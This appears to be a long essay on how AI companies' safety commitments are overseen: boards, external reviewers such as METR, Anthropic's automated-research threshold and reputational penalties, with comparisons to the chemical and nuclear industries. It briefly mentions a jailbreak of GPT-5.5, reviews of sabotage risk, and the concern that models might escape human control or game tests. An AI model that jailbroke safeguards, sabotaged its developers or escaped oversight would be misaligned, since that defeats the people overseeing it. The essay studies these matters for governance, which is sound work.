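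The stronger of these bodies arguably constrain managers even though they almost never overrule them in public. Directors and trustees can read material that no outsider sees, and a board can replace a chief executive in an afternoon, faster than any regulator could. Managers know this, so they have a reason not to propose something the board would refuse, and when they hold back, there is no veto for outsiders to see. Anthropic's trustees are also free of the financial interest that distorts most corporate oversight, and they have a public platform in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which closes with their commentary.

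The founders' voting control can also protect a cautious decision from investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). At most public companies, a chief executive who held back the next product so soon after a listing would have to worry about being voted out, but Anthropic's public shareholders do not have enough votes to do that.

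The pause is evidence of what Anthropic's managers were willing to do, but little evidence of what anyone could have forced them to do. Amodei announced it in his own essay. If he had wanted to release the models instead, the same voting structure would have protected that decision from any shareholder who thought it reckless. Founder control makes the company's behavior depend more on the founders' judgment, so whether it is good for safety depends on who they are and how they change over time and under pressure.

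These bodies have mixed results on the five tests of an external enforcer, and do best on the test of having a judge the company cannot choose or dismiss. Anthropic's managers do not appoint the trustees, and the trustees do not need Anthropic's money. But if founders and employees can vote to override the trust, it fails this test in the kind of dispute it exists for. OpenAI's committee has an independent chairman, but it answers to a board that includes Altman and has mostly the same members as the board of the business. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Safety Advisory Group fail this test outright.

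A board can impose consequences that the company's managers cannot lawfully refuse, as OpenAI's did, but it cannot bind the company itself, because in law the board's decision is the company's decision. If the directors halt a model, the company has restrained itself, and the same directors or their successors can change their minds. The same limit applies to fixed rules. Anthropic's managers can't rewrite its policy without the board, which is more protection than OpenAI's framework offers, but the company as a whole can rewrite it at any time.

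In an ordinary release at either company, the chief executive or a close colleague decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic takes that decision away from its managers only when they admit to relying on marginal risk.

All of these bodies have trouble getting good evidence. Directors and trustees work part-time and read reports by people who work for the chief executive. They can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask for, which was Toner's main complaint about OpenAI. Anthropic sends the internal comments along with the report, which helps because a worried employee's objection can then reach a trustee without a press leak. The trustees' most useful power may be their right to demand an external review, because it lets them show the evidence to someone outside the company who knows how to find the flaws in a test.

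## Companies judging their own compliance

Every frontier developer self-certifies, since its own executives decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Outsiders now take part in some of the work before that decision, and the terms for their involvement are easy to confuse.

An external tester runs experiments on a model and reports the results. An external reviewer reads the company's evidence and publishes an opinion on it. An auditor checks the company's conduct against a standard, as an accountant checks its books. None of them can make the company do anything unless a law or a contract gives their findings some effect. The table applies the five tests of an enforcer to each arrangement as it usually works in AI.

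| Arrangement | Rule the company cannot rewrite | Evidence it does not select | Judgment it does not make | Consequence it cannot refuse | Judge it cannot choose or dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | No | No | No | No | No |
| External testing | No | In part, since the tester runs its own experiments | No | No | Rarely |
| External review | No | Rarely | An opinion only | No | Rarely |
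| Audit | Only if an outsider wrote the standard | In part | Yes | Only with a law or contract behind it | Rarely |
| Enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The third party could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the trustees, but the check would not cover whether the report was right.

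### Where judgment enters

Anthropic has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The policy gives no number for how much help is significant, so the company has to decide that itself. It has to judge, for instance, whether saving a student a week in the library is enough, or whether the model must be able to correct a failed experiment.

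The company then has to decide whether its evidence shows that much help. Anthropic's tests had not settled the question when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway, saying that it could not rule out the danger. Another company could have read the same inconclusive results less cautiously and announced that it had found no proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

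Finally, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how hard this is for an outsider to check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, found a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past the model's protections) after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

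The company also has an interest in what it finds. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic cited this incentive not to declare a crossing as a reason for the 2026 rewrite. Removing the promise to pause weakened the incentive, so Anthropic's findings became more credible partly because they now have fewer consequences.

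### The threshold for automated research

All of these judgments arose in 2026 over AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready. Anthropic added a threshold for this capability in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since.

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 rewrite kept only the higher level, which it defined as compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Removing the lower level also removed a promise to develop an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced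 the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic revised the definition again in April 2026 and described the changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. A further revision on July 8 excluded progress that is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI's help, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one. The reasoning is sensible, but the change also narrows the threshold, and Anthropic made it a week before July 15, the date of the models that its next Risk Report assessed.

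Under the current wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
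- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling that rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

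It also takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra, who is on METR's staff but did not work on its study of Anthropic, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, or about four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

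Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

METR had much better access to evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models than any previous outsider. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and not everyone on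 the team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

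Whether this crosses the threshold is debatable. METR's central estimate is almost exactly the required doubling, and its guess about the cause easily meets a standard of plausibility. But METR compared against the pace in 2024 and 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, the acceleration by the policy's measure would be smaller. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's official *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that a crossing by mid-July was plausible, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had then was low.

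The more damaging finding was METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

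Readers of the public report could not tell that Anthropic was so close to its own threshold, or that the company thought it might have crossed it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may still have been a fair summary of a central estimate just below two.

METR published both documents on November 5. The same week, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. The wording also let Anthropic say it had crossed the threshold without conceding that its August finding had been wrong.

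Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it shortly before applying it, and chose when and on what grounds to declare it met. The timing is consistent with METR having forced the declaration, but Anthropic was already moving that way before the report came out, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

### What outside reviewers can do

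As written, Anthropic's policy sets good terms for external review. Reviewers receive the whole Risk Report, except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold. They have 30 days to comment on the strength of the evidence and on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

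Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and until it decides that one has, an outside review happens only if the trust requests it or the company volunteers. The policy also lets reviewers start up to a week after the report has gone to the board and the trust, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report.

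Anthropic has invited more review than it had to. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example, for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report for a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate. Part of the case relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff that was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before automating it fully. METR reported roughly that kind of speedup at Anthropic in the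 autumn.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. The criticism therefore had some effect on the report, but it could not affect the release of Opus 4.6 because the model was already in use.

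Even a reviewer with good access sees only what the company shows it. The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether withholding it was appropriate. During the autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

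Anthropic's control over what METR can publish has varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a section of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the study of research acceleration, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster.

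The reason for the redactions is serious and partly concerns safety. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them on grounds of safety and commercial sensitivity, but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. As a result, METR asks the public to trust its judgment on the central question, much as Anthropic did before. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to lose from an unwelcome answer.

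People disagree about how much outside review by METR limits a company's power to judge its own compliance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR takes donations, and it accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment from them. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

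METR's conduct since Gyges wrote in September counters part of the charge. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR publicly contradicted the company on a question of great interest to investors, where a captured reviewer would have been vaguer. The point about authority still holds, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions.

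Anthropic has since widened that access. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Some people now want the law to require this arrangement. The six evaluators now working at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

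The UK AI Security Institute is more independent than any of these groups because the British government funds it and appoints its head. But it relies on developers to give it models to test, and it cannot stop a launch if a developer gives it too little time or the wrong version. It broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in an afternoon but had no power to require another test.

None of these outsiders can force a company to act when they disagree with it. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers to explain where they disagree, but it does not require the company to reply, change its assessment or delay a model.

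### The record of promises kept and missed

Studies of whether companies keep their promises must rely mostly on what the companies disclose. The most systematic one, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, covered sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. The researchers used public evidence to score each company against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

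This study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' promises than that companies broke them. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and one that protected its weights extremely well but published nothing about it would have scored zero, the same as one with no protection.

The Seoul commitments raise a similar problem. Outsiders can see which signatories published a framework, but it is harder to tell whether those companies follow their frameworks.

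Safety reports are easier to check because anyone can see whether a model came with one. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's testing and limits. Google published a short one about three weeks later and said the original release had been experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

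OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without publishing a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had an arguable case, because the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the existing frontier, and it already had stronger models on sale. But the case shows that a company also has discretion over which models its promises cover, before it judges whether it has kept them.

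Some commitments never appear as broken because the company withdrew them first. Anthropic's original policy committed it to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company dropped that commitment on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it released its first model under the third level, ASL-3. On May 14, eight days before that release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

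Anthropic explained both changes by arguing that few employees could steal the weights, and that outsiders seeking help with a weapon were more likely to jailbreak the model. That may well be correct. But a study of Anthropic's conduct in late May would have found it in compliance on both points under the policy then in force, and might not have under the policy from March.

The company did keep the larger promise. To release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to tighten its security and run filters on conversations about dangerous biology and chemistry. In the company's research, an earlier version of these filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. OpenAI also lost development time because of its restrictions on Astra in 2026. These cases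 show that a company judging its own compliance can reach findings against its commercial interest, even with no enforcer to demand them.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest company-by-company ratings, which cover much more than whether developers kept their promises. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it probably grades harshly, but that doesn't explain the gap between the top three and the rest.

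### Whether anyone else could judge

Companies can reasonably defend self-certification on the grounds that nobody else knows enough to judge. Developers have the models, the training records and the people who can interpret them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included, so an outside judge without that data would have missed it.

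But METR got the data, and a handful of people needed only eleven weeks to reach a view that McCandlish said largely matched his own. Developers' knowledge is therefore a better reason to give an outside judge access than to let developers judge themselves. The main constraint may be a shortage of people who can do this work. METR can't spend eleven weeks inside each company every time that company trains a model. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organizations exist for external review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to be a customer.

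The other defence is that the science of testing AI is too young for fixed rules. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top. Anthropic says that its own automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and four revisions in less than two years support this. A law that had fixed the October 2024 wording would now enforce a definition that Anthropic, at least, no longer thinks measures the right thing.

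Unsettled science is a good argument against rigid thresholds, but it does not show that companies should have the final say. Regulators often exercise judgment where the science is unsettled. A drug agency has no formula for weighing an ambiguous trial, yet the manufacturer does not get to approve its own drug. Uncertainty arguably makes the choice of judge more important, because an interested party has little room to interpret a clear test in its own favor.

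In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts the premise about the science but concludes that companies should publish their evidence so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety, because companies do not yet make the kind of standardized claims that anyone could verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. On this view, the redactions in November weakened one report and also kept the best available data from the people who might have worked out how to judge the next one.

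Anthropic's errors so far have been fairly small, and METR agreed with its conclusion about catastrophic risk in both the February and the August reports. But the miscounted survey answer and the public wording about a factor of two both made the company's position look more comfortable than it was. Two errors are too few to establish a bias, and the decision on Claude Opus 4 was a cautious one. Still, people tend to make this kind of mistake when they check their own work and expect it to be fine. The public learned of both errors because Anthropic had let an outsider review its work.

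## Reputation as a penalty

An outsider who catches an AI company breaking its safety framework can publicize the breach, but cannot fine the company or stop a release. Customers who learn of it might buy elsewhere, employees might leave, and investors or governments might withdraw support. A company that fears this enough may keep its promises without an enforcer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, expected them to work partly this way, because companies would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards.

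The argument needs five premises:

- Outsiders can see the breach.
- They can attribute it to the company responsible.
- They care about it.
- They can withdraw something the company needs.
- The company expects to lose more than it gains from the breach.

Reputation deters a breach only if *p* × *L* > *G*, where *G* is what the breach is worth to the company, *p* is the probability that outsiders see it and trace it to the company, and *L* is what the company loses when they do. Suppose that launching a model early is worth $1 billion and that outsiders catch one breach in four. Reputation would then deter the breach only if the company expected to lose more than $4 billion when caught.

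### Who could impose the penalty

Employees see the most of a developer's safety practices. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, says in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the company's 2026 policy from January 2025, more than a year before outsiders could read it. Governments see whatever developers let them test. Investors in a listed company get financial accounts and risk disclosures, but learn little from them about how well a filter blocks questions about weapons. Customers probably see the least, since a model with weak safeguards may do their work just as well as one with strong ones.

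Anyone can tell which company failed to publish a safety report, but a breach is harder to attribute when the commitment depends on the company's own judgment. Employees may know who approved a decision and why, and governments and large investors can pay experts to investigate. Most customers can't, and the public may blame the whole industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

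Employees are also the most likely to care, because some joined a company for its safety promises. Business customers have good reason to worry about leaks and outages, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Investors care about a broken promise if it threatens their returns, but launching earlier may increase those returns.

Governments have several priorities, and safety may not come first. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, the US Defense Department was threatening the company over its limits on military use of its models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* put both events in one headline. The threats may have been unrelated to the policy change, but they show that a government can use its power as a customer to punish a company for keeping a restriction.

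Customers, investors, employees and governments can all withdraw support from a company. Customers can switch to a rival, though the rival's safeguards may be worse. New investors can refuse to put money in, but existing shareholders can only sell their shares, which lowers the share price without taking cash from the company. Employees have a stronger threat if they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but a company can usually replace one researcher who resigns on principle. A government can cancel contracts, and unlike the others it can also change the law.

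The hardest condition to meet is that the loss from a breach exceeds the gain, because the company gains quickly, while the loss depends on many people being willing to give something up to impose it. A large customer or a united staff could probably impose a big enough loss, but neither is known to have done so over a broken safety framework.

### The reaction to Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic's new policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the company's promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic announced the change itself, so nobody had to discover it or work out who was responsible. The case is therefore a good test of whether people care about such a change and whether they can penalize a company for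 it.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so critics who called the change a broken promise relied heavily on how the company's employees had described the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. An earlier critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would stay the same. Mowshowitz accepts that reading of the comment but thinks that, if Anthropic broke no commitment, its use of the word "commitment" was highly misleading.

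Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, objected that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when circumstances turn unfavorable, which is when Anthropic dropped this one. He also argued that the company had already benefited from the promise, which had helped it recruit people worried about safety, answer critics, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

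Thomas conceded part of this, writing that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that the voluntary version was meant to test whether if-then rules worked before a legislature adopted them, and that it had shown how hard it is to set precise thresholds years ahead.

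Many of the same critics still preferred an open revision to a silent breach. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a model that would have forced the decision. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. This position is coherent. If outsiders forgive every broken promise that comes with a good explanation, a company can make promises freely and explain later. But punishing an honest revision as harshly as a concealed breach gives the next company less reason to be honest.

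### What it cost Anthropic

No public evidence shows that Anthropic lost employees, customers or funding because of the change. Mowshowitz reports a great deal of anger but gives no figures for such losses. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) notes that the change came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. This doesn't show that investors approved of the change, but there is no sign that it deterred them. Nine months later Anthropic sold shares to the public.

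Anthropic could have suffered a real loss that this record doesn't show. Nobody counts the researchers who decided not to apply, and a fast-growing company can lose some customers and still report higher sales. But what Anthropic had done was public knowledge, so secrecy can't explain why the penalty was so hard to find. In the inequality, *p* was close to 1, and *L* was still too small for outsiders to detect.

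The clearest penalty was a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that they no longer took Anthropic's corporate statements at face value. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April traders put the chance at roughly zero. Mowshowitz expects the episode to make agreements between developers and governments harder, because each side will doubt the other's promises. That could be the greatest harm, and much of it would fall on people other than Anthropic.

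Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for a long time at significant cost. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November may yet meet that standard. But it would be weak evidence for the old kind of promise, because Anthropic decided on the pause at the time. Mowshowitz had written that he had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to do so later.

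### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a larger test because researchers could compare companies that joined a voluntary program with those that did not. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over a decade. The most damaging event was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Association members had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

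The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but let them choose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox wrote.

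The program had 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

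Firms that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and dirtier than similar firms that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That second method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore much better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

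The study also has limits, which King and Lenox acknowledge. Their models explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at about their old pace while non-members sped up, possibly because the program drew public attention to the firms outside it.

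King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen". A dirty company could adopt the same codes as a clean one, and outsiders who saw only the membership could not tell them apart. The industry also shared a reputation, which the association could protect by improving public relations instead of reducing pollution. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when one company's failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

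AI safety frameworks could create the same confusion, because a company can satisfy a demand for a framework by publishing a weak one. But outsiders can read and compare the frameworks, which gives them more information than a membership list would.

The chemical industry later tightened its program. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

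### The nuclear industry

American nuclear operators did much better with a system that relied heavily on embarrassment. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety. His title comes from the head of one utility, who told his peers that each company was a hostage of every other because another accident anywhere could end the industry.

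INPO's inspectors visit plants and grade them. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote a chief executive who called INPO's annual meeting "management by embarrassment". The executive said that INPO's president showed the chief executives of all the utilities each utility's grade, by name. Those with the best grades got praise and a plaque, and those with the worst had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

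At first INPO also sent its written reports to the whole industry, but nervous chief executives did not want harsh reports circulated, and the inspectors softened their language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its own chief executive later said that discussions became more candid. Publicity can therefore weaken the evidence that a reputational penalty depends on. AI reviewers face a similar problem if a company will show them more on condition that they publish less.

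Embarrassment alone didn't always get managers to fix safety problems. Repeated INPO evaluations found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, and the managers resisted. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive, and an industry panel then criticized the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had already ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The board had a strong reason to heed the criticism because the company had to get the plant reopened.

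American nuclear plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, and unplanned outages became rarer after Three Mile Island. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because ownership also became more concentrated, regulators changed their oversight, and new pricing rules rewarded reliable plants. Every American plant belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group, so this evidence is weaker in design than the chemical study.

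INPO also had strong outside support. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its own assessment to the NRC, and in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

A second threat is the loss of insurance. The NRC has required each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, which at the time only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited provided. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that this company still insures essentially the whole American industry. The insurer also receives INPO's evaluations and checks them for problems that could make a plant uninsurable, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible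 to get insurance.

Under price regulation, an owner could recover only its approved costs, so it gained little by running a plant past its safe limits. Taylor and Wolak warn that open electricity markets weaken this protection. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the wholesale price reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, an owner unsure whether a valve was safe had a strong reason to wait for the price to fall before shutting down.

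| What supported INPO | The position in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can close a plant | US developers need no operating license that a regulator could withdraw |
| An insurer that reads the evaluations | No equivalent compulsory insurance |
| One accident could end the whole industry | An accident could hurt every developer, but many businesses now depend on AI |
| Little profit from taking extra risk, at least under price regulation | Large profits from releasing a better model first |
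| Utilities that mostly did not compete for customers | Developers that compete directly for customers and staff |

Frontier developers share some of the nuclear industry's exposure to one another's mistakes. They are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But Taylor and Wolak point out that nuclear power had ready substitutes, whereas people regard the financial sector as essential, and this protected it from a similar backlash after 2008. AI is becoming more like finance, so a serious accident might bring stricter rules for everyone without threatening the companies' existence.

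The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also saw self-policing as a way to make drilling safer, and wanted it to "supplement governmental enforcement" (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011). An AI version of INPO could do a lot of good in the same supporting role, but its private rankings would have much less force without a regulator or an insurer to back them.

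### The risk of making a specific promise

Outsiders can catch a company breaking a promise only if they can tell what it promised. Before attention turned to Anthropic's safety policy, many people believed the company had said it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did advance it, and people still argue about whether it had promised not to, because much of the evidence is in private conversations. For the pledge to pause, Habryka had what he called "great receipts", since he could point to published text and public comments.

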